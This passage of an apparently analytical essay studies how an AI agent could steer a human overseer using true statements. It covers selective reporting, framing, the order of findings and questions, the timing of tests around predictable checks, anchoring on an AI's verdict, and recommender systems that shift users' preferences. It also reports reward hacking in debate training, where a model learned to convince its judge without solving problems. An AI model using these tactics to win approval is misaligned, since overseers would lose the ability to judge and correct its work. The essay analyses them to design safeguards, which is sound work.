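The two models differ mainly in what the sender knows when he makes his choice. Milgrom's salesman knows the facts before he decides what to reveal, so the buyer can treat silence as bad news. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor chooses an investigation before he knows the result. The judge sees which investigation he chose and hears the result, so she has no silence to interpret. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome would be the same if he could withhold results, as long as the judge knew which investigation he had run and could verify anything he reported.

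They also prove that no other way of communicating with a rational receiver gives the sender a better result. The prosecutor could not raise convictions above 60% even by lying, because the judge would account for the possibility of lies.

A similar ceiling applies to an overseer. A rational overseer who starts out 50% confident in each plan, and approves only those she is at least 90% sure about, will approve at most 56% of plans, whatever the agent does. If she approved more, her average confidence across all plans would have to be above the 50% she started with. But in 71% of cases, the naive reader of the four most favourable findings reaches 94% confidence. An agent can therefore get a naive reader to approve more plans than anyone could get a rational one to approve, without stating anything false.

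### How people read selected evidence

Real readers fall somewhere between the two. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested this at a laboratory in Bonn. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Each participant first saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computerised source then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding others only if there were fewer than three. The source resembles a chatbot that selects true facts its user will agree with.

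The participants knew the rule and had to pass a quiz on it before starting. Those who had guessed "above 100" could therefore work out that any number they didn't see was below 100, and so about 70 on average.

In one task, participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, while two numbers stayed hidden. The correct estimate was 110, which counts each hidden number as 70, and the naive estimate was 130, the average of the visible numbers. Participants' mean answer was about 119. A control group that saw the same numbers plus a "70" in place of each hidden one gave a mean answer of 110. Across all eight tasks, participants' answers were on average about halfway between the correct and naive estimates.

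This average combines two different kinds of participant, those who corrected fully for the hidden numbers and those who ignored them completely. Together they made up 87% of the participants who answered consistently enough for Enke to identify their method. Only about half of all participants were that consistent, but the rest also neglected the hidden numbers to some extent.

Most participants had the necessary skills. When Enke asked for the average of numbers known to be above 100, or below it, almost 80% gave the right answer. Many seem not to have thought about the numbers they couldn't see. A one-line hint to pay attention to those numbers cut average neglect from 0.5 to 0.3, where 1 means ignoring them completely. Neglect also increased when the visible numbers were harder to average, even though the hidden ones were just as easy to work out. Understanding a technical report is much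 harder than averaging six numbers, so an overseer may be even more likely to neglect what the report leaves out.

Participants who had received feedback on six similar tasks neglected the hidden numbers just as much. In an earlier version of the experiment, it also didn't help to show participants the answers of two other people who had received the same selected numbers. Participants mostly kept their own answers. A committee that reads one slanted report might therefore do little better than a single overseer.

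Enke's participants faced a computer that had no stake in their answers. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether unravelling happens in a simple game with people as both senders and receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. They withheld more when they expected receivers to be less sceptical about silence, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough unless they got repeated feedback. An AI that can predict its overseer's reactions would have the same advantage as these senders.

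The two experiments had conflicting results on whether feedback helps, perhaps because six practice tasks are too few. Overseers are likely to get less feedback than the participants in either experiment. If an overseer rejects a plan, she may never find out whether it would have worked, and if she approves the alloy, years may pass before it corrodes.

*Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) again found strong selection neglect in a game where people could learn from the results of others' investments. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. A likely reason is that skilled investors avoid bad projects, so there are fewer failures to see. If the same is true of reports, a naive overseer would be worse off with an agent who is better at selecting what to report.

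None of these experiments used professional overseers, and an engineer who reads test reports every day may well have learned to ask what is missing. But Enke's participants knew exactly how the source selected its numbers, which an overseer usually doesn't. The evidence is strong enough to conclude that ordinary true statements can mislead general readers, but not to estimate how large the effect would be for a trained overseer.

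### Why resembling the overseer makes it worse

Keeping the agent's behaviour close to the overseer's own could make her more likely to read its reports naively. People expect a salesman to leave things out of his brochure. An overseer who tries to be fair in her own reports has less reason to expect such omissions in a report she could have written herself. If reports like that usually come from fair writers, reading them naively is the right policy, as the first column of the table shows.

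Restricting the agent to actions the overseer would also take removes some of the clues that might have made her suspicious. An unrestricted agent might exaggerate, or write something so strange that she would start to wonder about its motives. The effect of Enke's one-line hint suggests that small reminders like these matter.

The overseer might notice a pattern over many reports. If half of all plans are bad, fair reports should lean against a plan as often as they lean in favour, so an agent that recommended every plan would soon stand out. But an agent that cared about only one plan could report fairly on all the others. A single report with four favourable findings would not look suspicious, because fair writers produce such reports too.

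One remedy is to decide beforehand how results will be selected. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention that major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result. An overseer could require the agent to list its tests before running them and then report every result. She would also have to choose the tests herself, or at least check how strict they were, because the prosecutor's method works even when he hides nothing. These requirements are practical for laboratory tests, but harder to apply to open-ended research, where nobody knows beforehand which findings will matter.

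### An opponent who supplies what was left out

In the kind of debate Kosoy hoped for, an opponent who could report four of the ten findings would report four unfavourable ones. Even a naive reader would then see four findings on each side and stay at 50%, the correct estimate.

Over all plans, the naive reader would decide correctly 77% of the time, exactly as often as the sceptical reader did with the one-sided report. The naive reader doesn't need to know how either AI selected its findings, but she does have to read up to eight findings instead of four. With eight findings picked at random, she would decide correctly 83% of the time, so the debate protects her from a slanted writer but doesn't help her as much as an honest one would.

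The opponent also needs to be able to report enough findings. If each side could report only two, almost every report would be a tie, and she would be right just 55% of the time. Real debaters could do better, since findings differ in strength and each side can explain why the other's points are weak.

Researchers have compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Julian Michael, who ran one of the first such experiments, summarised the early results in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. In the most common set-up, a judge chooses between two answers to a question about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge cannot read. The debaters have read the story and can show the judge quotations that the system verifies as genuine. A consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always follows the consultant's advice chooses correctly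 50% of the time.

This is quite close to the ten-findings problem. The quotations are true, the adviser chooses them, and the judge can't see the rest.

In 2023, Michael and colleagues hired about half of New York University's debate team to play the advisers. Judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. In 2024, Akbir Khan, Dan Valentine, John Hughes and colleagues got the same result with language models as debaters and humans as judges. They also found that judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as consultants got stronger.

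The result for stronger consultants came from an AI judge that sided with the consultant about 90% of the time, which was far too often. Since half of the consultants were arguing for the wrong answer, the judge's accuracy could not exceed about 60%. Michael's group therefore trained a better calibrated judge and repeated the experiment. The new judge's accuracy rose as the debaters improved, but none of the consultancy arrangements the group tested produced a significant improvement.

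Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind had less success with debate in 2024. They used weaker language models to judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including difficult exam questions with no text to quote from. According to Michael, they found no benefit from debate on the exam questions. This may be because debate helps a judge who lacks facts that someone can show her, but not one who lacks the expertise to follow the argument. An overseer reading about alloys may lack both the facts and the expertise.

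The language models in the 2024 experiments are now well behind the best ones. In consultancy, an adviser was as likely to be wrong as right, which gave the judges more reason to be sceptical than an overseer would have when reading an ordinary report. The experiments may therefore underestimate how much a one-sided adviser can mislead people. Michael also doubts that debate can settle what an overseer wants, because debaters would need to understand the overseer's values to know which arguments are relevant.

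More recently, Google DeepMind researchers used debate to train a model, rather than only to help a judge reach a decision. In Brown-Cohen and Kenton's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model called Alice solves competition mathematics problems and a second model, Bob, criticises each solution. A language model reads the exchange and decides whether Alice's solution is correct, and this verdict determines the reward.

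When Alice was trained without Bob, the judge's ratings kept rising, but the share of correct solutions soon peaked and then fell. Alice had learned to convince the judge without solving the problem. This happened in every version tested. With Bob, accuracy reached a higher level and stayed there. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between Alice's best accuracy without Bob and the accuracy of a model trained on the correct answers.

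Bob also learned to manipulate the judge by writing in bold and capital letters and insisting that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. When the researchers let Bob write as much as he liked, accuracy collapsed during training, so they limited the length of the criticism the judge could see. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that this limit might also exclude some valid criticism. They point out that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models are trying to win, and that models already misaligned could work together to fool the judge.

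Mathematics is also an easier case than the report on the alloy, because a solution contains everything Bob needs to find the error. A report that leaves out the corrosion contains no error, so the opponent can help only if it has access to the original findings. If the agent ran the tests and is the only one with the results, an opponent that has only the finished report is no better able than the overseer to identify what is missing.

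## Framing, order and timing

An agent can also steer an overseer without omitting or changing any facts. It can report all ten findings about the alloy and still choose how to word them (framing), how to sequence them (order) and when to send them (timing).

An agent has to choose how to frame a report, what to put first and when to deliver it, just as a doctor has to give either the survival rate or the death rate first. An overseer writing the report herself might start with either the good figure or the bad one, so neither order would make a reader suspicious.

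A cap on the density ratio hardly restricts choices of framing, order and timing. If the overseer would use each of two wordings half the time, an agent that always uses the same one uses it only twice as often as she would. Under a cap of 10 for the whole report, the agent could fix three choices of this kind, because 2 × 2 × 2 is 8. Her safety then depends on how much a few ordinary choices can change her judgment.

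### The same facts in different words

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes for fighting a hypothetical disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The programmes were the same, but only 22% of this group chose the first.

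Tversky and Kahneman explain this by saying that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and that each further life counts for a little less than the one before. Suppose the value of a gain or loss grows with the square root of the number of lives. If the options are worded as lives saved, people start from everyone being dead, so saving 200 people for certain is worth 14.1 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth only 8.2. If the options are worded as deaths, people start from everyone being alive, so 400 certain deaths come to -20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths comes to -16.3, which makes the gamble look better.

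A gap of 50 percentage points suggests that at least half of these students would have chosen differently with the other wording. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, so expertise doesn't obviously prevent it. Replications have generally found the reversal too, though it is often smaller.

The disease problem has no correct answer, since a reasonable person could prefer either programme. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems does have one. They asked 150 people to make two choices:

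- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000;
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000.

Most people (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, these choices give a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, which is better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman added up the amounts and showed the combined options to another 86 people, all of them chose the better pair.

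An agent that needs approval for two related plans can request it for both together or for each separately. Both approaches are normal in an office, but separate requests could lead the overseer to approve a combination that she would reject if she saw the total. This is corruption even by the strict standard of accuracy, because the combination is worse by her own values.

The way a safety measure is described can also affect how people judge it. Tversky and Kahneman report an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that cuts the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine less attractive when told it worked in half of all cases than when told it worked fully against one of two equally likely strains. Similarly, an overseer might think more highly of a monitor that catches every failure of one kind than of a monitor that catches half of all failures, even if both catch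 the same number.

### When an AI writes the summary

Language models sometimes change the tone of what they summarise without being asked to. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four models summarise 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The two labels differed in about 22% of cases.

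Most of these changes were a single step to or from neutral. Full reversals between positive and negative occurred in at most 4% of any model's summaries. The changes had no consistent direction. For product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. By contrast, Quan concludes in *Soft Deception by Design* that AI-generated review summaries systematically inflate sentiment, most of all where consumers have the least other information.

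A changed label doesn't always mean the summary is misleading. One of Alessa and colleagues' examples is a long review of a tablet computer that starts with praise and ends with the customer returning the tablet. The labelling model rated the review neutral and the summary negative, but stressing the return seems fair because the customer was "disappointed". The summary also leaves out some of the praise, so the measure reflects selection as well as framing.

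UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a later test by the research group, in which 70 people read either original product reviews or AI-written summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The researchers picked examples with extreme changes in framing, such as from negative to positive, so the effect may not hold for typical summaries. Participants also only said whether they would buy the products, which were headsets and radios, and didn't spend any money.

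Extreme examples still matter when an agent can choose among summaries. In the first study, the models turned a negative product review into a positive summary 1.4% to 2.2% of the time. If such a model were the base policy, an agent under a density-ratio cap of 10 could do this in roughly one summary in five.

Telling a model to be careful may not help much. When Alessa and colleagues instructed one model not to alter the sentiment of product reviews, the share of changed labels rose from 14.5% to 15.2%. The models in these experiments were small or old, and today's best models may well summarise more faithfully. But a more skilled agent would also find it easier to slant a summary on purpose.

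### The order of questions

A group's decision can depend on the order in which it votes on the options. Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose a new fleet of aircraft. They designed the agenda to steer the vote towards their own preferences, and it did. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they conclude that in some circumstances one can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda.

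Suppose three reviewers have to decide whether to switch a factory to the new alloy, run a pilot, or keep the old alloy. Their preferences are as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Switch | Pilot | Keep |
| Reviewer 2 | Keep | Pilot | Switch |
| Reviewer 3 | Pilot | Switch | Keep |

Two of the three prefer the pilot to switching, and two of the three prefer it to keeping the old alloy, so the pilot would win a direct vote against either alternative.

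Suppose the agent wants the factory to switch. It first asks, "Shall we run a pilot?" If each reviewer votes for the side that includes their favourite option, Reviewers 1 and 2 both vote no. The group then chooses between switching and keeping the old alloy, and Reviewers 1 and 3 vote to switch. If the agent had first asked whether to change anything, or whether to switch completely, the group would have chosen the pilot.

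Asking about the pilot first is a sensible way to start a meeting. The agent needs to know the reviewers' preferences, but it doesn't have to change them or say anything untrue.

Reviewer 2 could have prevented this by looking ahead. Dropping the pilot leads to her worst outcome, so she should have voted for the pilot. Discussion might help reviewers notice such things, but in an experiment that Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) designed to encourage group discussion, the agenda was still a predominant factor in the final choice. Plott and Levine cautioned that nobody yet knew how wide a range of circumstances this applied to, or exactly why the agenda had so much influence.

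This trick doesn't work on an overseer who works alone and has one consistent ranking, because her favourite wins every comparison. But she may not have such a ranking. If she compares plans two at a time on strength, cost and corrosion resistance, and picks whichever is better on more of them, each criterion counts like one reviewer's vote, and the trick can work on her too.

### The order of findings

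The order of evidence shouldn't matter to a reader who weighs everything correctly. The ten balanced findings about the alloy would leave her at 50% in any order, but only if she reads all of them.

Suppose the overseer starts out 50% confident in the plan, approves it once her confidence reaches 90%, and rejects it once her confidence falls to 10%. If the agent puts the five favourable findings first, she reaches 94% after four of them and approves the plan without reading the rest. If the agent puts the unfavourable findings first, she rejects the same plan after four. If the findings come in a random order, she approves the plan about 4% of the time and rejects it about 4% of the time. Otherwise, she reads all the findings and ends at 50%.

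A complete report can thus have the same effect as a selective one on a reader who stops early. With a cap of 10, the agent could still win approval for this evenly balanced plan 40% of the time. The overseer can easily prevent this by reading every finding before deciding. That is harder with a 200-page report, where she is likely to rely on a summary.

A summary can bring order effects back. Alessa and colleagues found that summaries resembled the first third of a text clearly more than the middle third in about 6% of cases, and in about 10% in the later version of the study, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa and colleagues, 2025). An agent could therefore have some influence over another AI's summary just by arranging the source documents.

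### Choosing the moment

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) reports the clearest experiment on timing. Participants repeatedly chose between a square on the left of the screen and one on the right. After each choice, they saw either a smiling face, which earned them one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, an AI adversary decided which of the squares would pay. It tried to make people choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so it couldn't make the target pay more often than the other.

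The researchers built the adversary in three steps:

1. They trained a neural network to predict the choices of 484 people who had done the same task without this adversary.
2. They used reinforcement learning to train the adversary against that network, rewarding it whenever the network chose the target.
3. They let the adversary play against 157 new people. The network followed each person's choices, and the adversary used its internal state to decide when to place the next rewards.

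The new participants chose the target 70% of the time. They would have chosen it 50% of the time if they had no preference between two equally rewarding squares.

In simulations, the adversary assigns rewards to the target when the person is likely to choose it, and to the other square when the person is unlikely to choose that one. People see only the result of the square they choose, so most of the other square's rewards go unnoticed. Some people tend to go back to the target after an unrewarded try at the other square, and the adversary learns to put a reward on the other square just after they have left it.

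The target really did pay better in the participants' experience, so they were not being foolish. Their mistake was to treat what they had seen as a fair sample, as a naive reader does with a report. Nobody had withheld a fact from a document, though. The adversary only had to predict where the participants would look.

An agent can mislead an overseer who checks its work at predictable times by choosing when to run each test. Suppose two methods of testing alloys fail equally often, and the agent prefers the first. It could run the first method on easy samples when she is likely to be watching and on difficult samples when she isn't, then do the reverse with the second method. The first method would look more reliable to her, even though the complete log was accurate and available. Spot checks at random times would prevent most of this, because the agent couldn't predict them.

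Dezfouli and colleagues also tested an adversary that received no information about how each person was responding. People had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and not press it when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of 350 trials. The adversary could change only when the rare symbols appeared. It spread them out but put more of them towards the end, when people were more likely to make errors. People made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

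This resembles the work of an overseer when she approves a long series of mostly harmless actions and has to catch the occasional bad one. An increase of 2.2 errors is modest, but one missed action might cause serious harm. A cap would protect her fairly well here, because an agent limited to the most favourable tenth of random orders could move the rare items back by an average of only about 28 places out of 350.

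In a third task, people invested money with the adversary over ten rounds, and it decided how much to repay. When its goal was to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first to gain their trust, then sharply reduced repayments, and repaid nothing in the last round. With a different goal, the same method made the two sides' total earnings more equal.

### Seeing the AI's verdict first

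When an AI helps to review reports, it matters whether the overseer sees its verdict before or after she forms her own, because of anchoring, the tendency of a judgment to stay close to whatever figure or verdict came first. Alessa and colleagues cite work by Choi and colleagues (2024) in which experts who used language models accepted the models' suggestions with little revision.

Accepting an AI's suggestions can improve an overseer's judgment, so it isn't corruption in itself. Suppose 100 reports contain a serious error and the overseer would catch 80 of them by herself. The AI flags 90 and passes the other ten. If she sees its verdict first, adopts it half the time and otherwise judges for herself, she will catch 81 of the 90 flagged reports and four of the ten that it passed. Her total rises from 80 to 85.

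Her average accuracy improves, but her judgment becomes less independent of the AI's. Of the ten flawed reports that the AI passed, she would have caught eight on her own, but with the AI's help she catches only four. The improvement may justify this loss if the AI's misses are honest mistakes. If the AI deliberately passed those ten to get them approved, it has halved her chance of stopping it while improving her overall record. Anyone who evaluated the arrangement by her average accuracy would conclude that it was working.

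She can avoid this by writing down her own verdict before she sees the AI's. She would still disagree with the AI about eight of the ten reports, and each disagreement would be a reason to look again. But she would have to review every report properly, which is often the work the AI was supposed to save her.

The AI can also influence the overseer through its explanations. In experiments on several tasks, researchers fitted a model of how people combine an AI's recommendation with its explanation, then used the model to alter the explanations. This moved participants towards whichever decision the researchers had chosen, and the participants often noticed nothing unusual. An overseer who records her verdict first can still be influenced this way if she revises it after reading the explanation.

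### How large the effects are

We have strong reason to be sceptical about some of these effects. Nudges, subtle changes in how a choice is presented, once seemed to work extremely well. In a famous example, making organ donation the default raised people's willingness to donate by 16% to 57%. The British and US governments set up teams to develop such methods.

Researchers often measure the size of an effect by Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups divided by the spread within them. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average $d$ of 0.43. If people were evenly split on a decision, an effect of that size would raise the share saying yes from 50% to about 67%. But studies that find nothing are less likely to be published, which inflates such averages. When Maier and colleagues corrected for this, the average fell to 0.04, with a plausible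 range from 0.00 to 0.14. An effect of 0.04 would raise the share from 50% to less than 52%. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) cites the corrected result as a reason for doubt about nudging.

DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided much of the problem by looking at all the trials that two American nudge units had run, published or not. The average nudge still had a real effect, raising the share of people who did what it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, but this was about a sixth of the 8.7-point increase in trials from academic journals.

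These corrections are strong evidence against the idea that any small change in presentation will influence people, but weaker evidence about what a capable agent could achieve. The average effect could be near zero even if a few nudges have large effects, as long as most have none. An agent that could tell which ones worked would use only those. It could also adapt to one person, whereas a reminder letter is usually the same for everyone.

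Shani-Narkiss and colleagues tested an adaptive method in a competition that used the same task as Dezfouli and colleagues, with 25 rewards on each side. Their algorithm placed rewards on the target in a regular pattern, with slowly growing gaps. If a person tried the other side, the pattern stopped and resumed only after they had gone back to the target for a while. The idea was that people enjoy working out a pattern and dislike losing it. Participants chose the target 69.8% of the time, a $d$ of 1.16. Those who split their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, while the others found 24.6, so people earned less money by following the pattern.

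The competition also roughly shows how much adapting to each person adds. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the algorithm's designers, reports that people chose the target about 64% of the time under the team's best fixed schedule, which gave out most of the target's rewards early and never reacted to anyone's choices. So general knowledge of human behaviour was enough for 14 of the 20 percentage points, and reacting to each person added about six.

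But the general knowledge has to be right. In Dezfouli and colleagues' simulations, an adversary trained on a model of human choices got that model to choose the target 76% of the time. An adversary trained on a simple textbook learning rule got the same model to do so 58% of the time. Researchers disagree about the best source of such knowledge. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues see their result as support for psychological intuition, while the competition's organisers conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that quantitative models of choice worked best.

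The following table compares the main results by what the experimenters needed to know about the person.

| What changed | Result | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Saved" instead of "will die" | 72% chose the certain option, compared with 22% | People in general |
| Two choices shown separately instead of added up | 73% chose the worse pair, compared with 0% | People in general |
| Position of rare symbols | 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 | People in general |
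| Fixed schedule of rewards | 64% chose the target, compared with 50% for an even split | People in general |
| Rewards that reacted to each choice | 70% chose the target, compared with 50% for an even split | The person's choices so far |

Framing produces the largest effects, and an AI needs no model of the individual overseer to use it. But these effects come from problems that Tversky and Kahneman designed to reverse people's preferences, with options that were almost equally attractive to begin with. An overseer who has good reasons to prefer one plan should be much harder to sway. Framing is also one of the easier kinds of influence to counter, because she can ask for both versions of a figure or for the combined effect of several requests.

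The timing experiments were also artificial in that participants knew nothing about the squares except what they learned from the rewards, and each choice was worth one cent. An engineer judging an alloy has years of other knowledge, so 70% is probably far too high an estimate for her. But the adaptive algorithms had only 100 choices per person to learn from, and a system that serves the same person every day soon has thousands.

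## Gradual preference shift in recommender systems

A recommender system chooses posts, videos or articles for people, often thousands of times for the same person. A human editor might have made any one of these choices but perhaps would never have chosen the whole sequence. Recommenders are therefore a good test of whether ordinary actions stay harmless when an agent repeats them for months or years.

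The main worry is preference shift, a change in what a person wants caused by the system that serves them. Such a shift isn't necessarily bad, since someone whose music service gradually gets them to enjoy jazz has probably gained something. But the change may also benefit the system, whether or not it benefits the person.

Suppose a reader clicks on sport 60% of the time and on politics 40% of the time, and a system earns a point whenever it predicts the click. If it always predicts sport, it is right 60% of the time. If the reader's tastes change so that they click on sport 90% of the time, the same prediction is right 90% of the time. A system that earns points for clicks similarly gains when people come to like whatever the site has most of, or when a mild interest becomes a strong one.

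A system that maximises only the next click gains nothing by changing what someone will like next month. But companies increasingly use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a long period, as Carroll, Dragan and colleagues note in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), and a system trained this way can gain by shifting users' preferences. So can chatbots that learn from user feedback, and any agent rewarded for its overseer's approval. Such an agent would gain if its overseer came to prefer short reports with a firm recommendation, which are easy to write. Each report that moved her towards that preference could be one she might have written herself.

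### Simulated audiences

Even a recommender that learns only to predict the next click can change its users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) simulates a news site. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the reader clicks on something. The simulation assumes that each visit increases the reader's interest in the top article's topic, which is loosely based on the finding that people who have seen a fake story find it more believable. It also assumes that readers who like the top article come back more often, while those who dislike it come back less.

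Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method for tuning neural networks. They ran 20 recommenders side by side and, after every ten steps, replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. The scoring rule stayed the same, but a recommender whose earlier choices had made its readers more predictable scored better, so training made more copies of it. With this addition, accuracy rose faster, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps.

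The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, so a test on weak systems would have missed it. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the recommenders between separate audiences, so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in simpler tests but not on the news site.

The paper stresses that preference shift was built into its simulation, in which no reader ever gets bored of a topic. The result therefore shows that changing the training method can make a system exploit whatever influence it has, but it doesn't measure how much influence the system has over real readers.

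*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies a system that plans ahead. The system engages in "user tampering" if it ever makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations couldn't change anyone's preferences. In the paper's simulation, the system recommends 30 political articles to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each right-wing article makes this user more likely to click on left-wing ones later, up to a maximum of 75%.

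The system learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly recommended articles from the opposite side, which the user rarely clicked on. By the second half the user was more partisan, and the system recommended articles from the user's own side. It did the same with right-wing users and with four kinds of user that were not in its training. Nothing could polarise the centrist user in this simulation, so the system recommended articles that matched that user's existing tastes.

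A rough calculation shows that the longer a system serves someone, the smaller the preference shift needed to make the detour worthwhile. Showing the left-wing user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses the system 0.3 clicks on average, so seven such articles lose it 2.1 clicks. If 15 recommendations remain, the system recovers this loss once the user's click rate on left-wing articles has risen by 14 percentage points. If 1,500 remain, a rise of 0.14 points is enough.

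Each step would look innocent to an editor, since many critics of one-sided feeds want left-wing readers to see some right-wing articles. But an editor who used the three sources equally often would almost never produce the whole sequence. A cap on the whole history would therefore make the sequence very rare, while a loose cap on each choice would do little to prevent it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simple policy that recommended ten articles at random and then stuck to whichever source had done best. It got about as much engagement as the trained system, so a developer could have done without the polarising policy. But training produced that policy every time the researchers repeated it.

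They admit that their rule for how people polarise is greatly simplified. Carroll and colleagues instead based their simulated users on an economic model in which people partly choose their own tastes, favouring those they expect the feed to satisfy. Each taste is a direction on a circle, and in two regions of the circle people choose more consistently, which makes them easier to please. A recommender trained for long-run engagement moved users away from their original tastes and gathered them in one place on the circle. It got 31% more engagement than a recommender that maximised engagement only on the next choice, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes.

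The short-sighted recommender pushed people in the same direction, but less far, so removing the incentive to plan ahead reduces the shift without eliminating it. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which the long-run system would act on its incentive, and they expect real people's preferences to change in more complicated ways.

### Real feeds

Most field experiments on recommenders have measured political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to change what consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), some of these users got a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, instead of the usual algorithmic one. They spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or in polarisation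 over up to three months.

In a three-month experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced how much the treated group saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). These sources supplied 36% of what the treated group saw, compared with 54% for the control group. The reduction had no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims. They can rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. On an evenly split question, an effect of that size would change about five answers in a hundred. In the same project, showing users fewer reshared posts didn't change political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*.

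In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a site they built to look like YouTube. Participants spent 15 to 30 minutes watching videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, the site offered four more videos after each one. For some participants, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got two from each side. The slanted recommendations changed what people chose to watch but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes.

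The fourth experiment compared people who watched videos that were roughly equally extreme with people who watched videos that became steadily more extreme. The escalation had no substantial effect on attitudes either. This is some evidence that gradual escalation is not enough to radicalise most people, at least within half an hour.

Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 users in the months before the 2024 US election. After three days of normal use, a browser extension reordered participants' feeds for a week. A language model identified political posts that expressed several kinds of hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. When the extension moved these posts far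 down the feed, participants' feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100. When it instead added about 11 such posts a day from other participants' feeds, those feelings cooled by 2.5 degrees.

Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation. About 74% of participants reported no impact on their experience of X. Reposts, likes and time spent on the site did not change significantly, so a company that watched only those figures would probably have missed the effect too. Both estimates are imprecise (the warming could be from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees), and the final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

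The second experiment used X's own algorithm. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, it made them 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. It did not detectably change their party loyalties or dislike of the other party. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes.

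Gauthier and colleagues think this asymmetry arose partly because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists. People kept following these accounts after the algorithm was turned off, so their feeds still showed similar posts. But users who had originally chosen the chronological feed may also differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

These experiments show that changing the selection and order of ordinary posts can move attitudes a little without most people noticing. They give little support to the idea that a feed can transform most people within weeks. Feeling cooler towards a party isn't a factual error, so the experiments don't establish that anyone's judgment was corrupted. In their simulations, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing more from the other party always increases polarisation, but Piccardi and colleagues note that earlier field experiments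 have found both increases and decreases.

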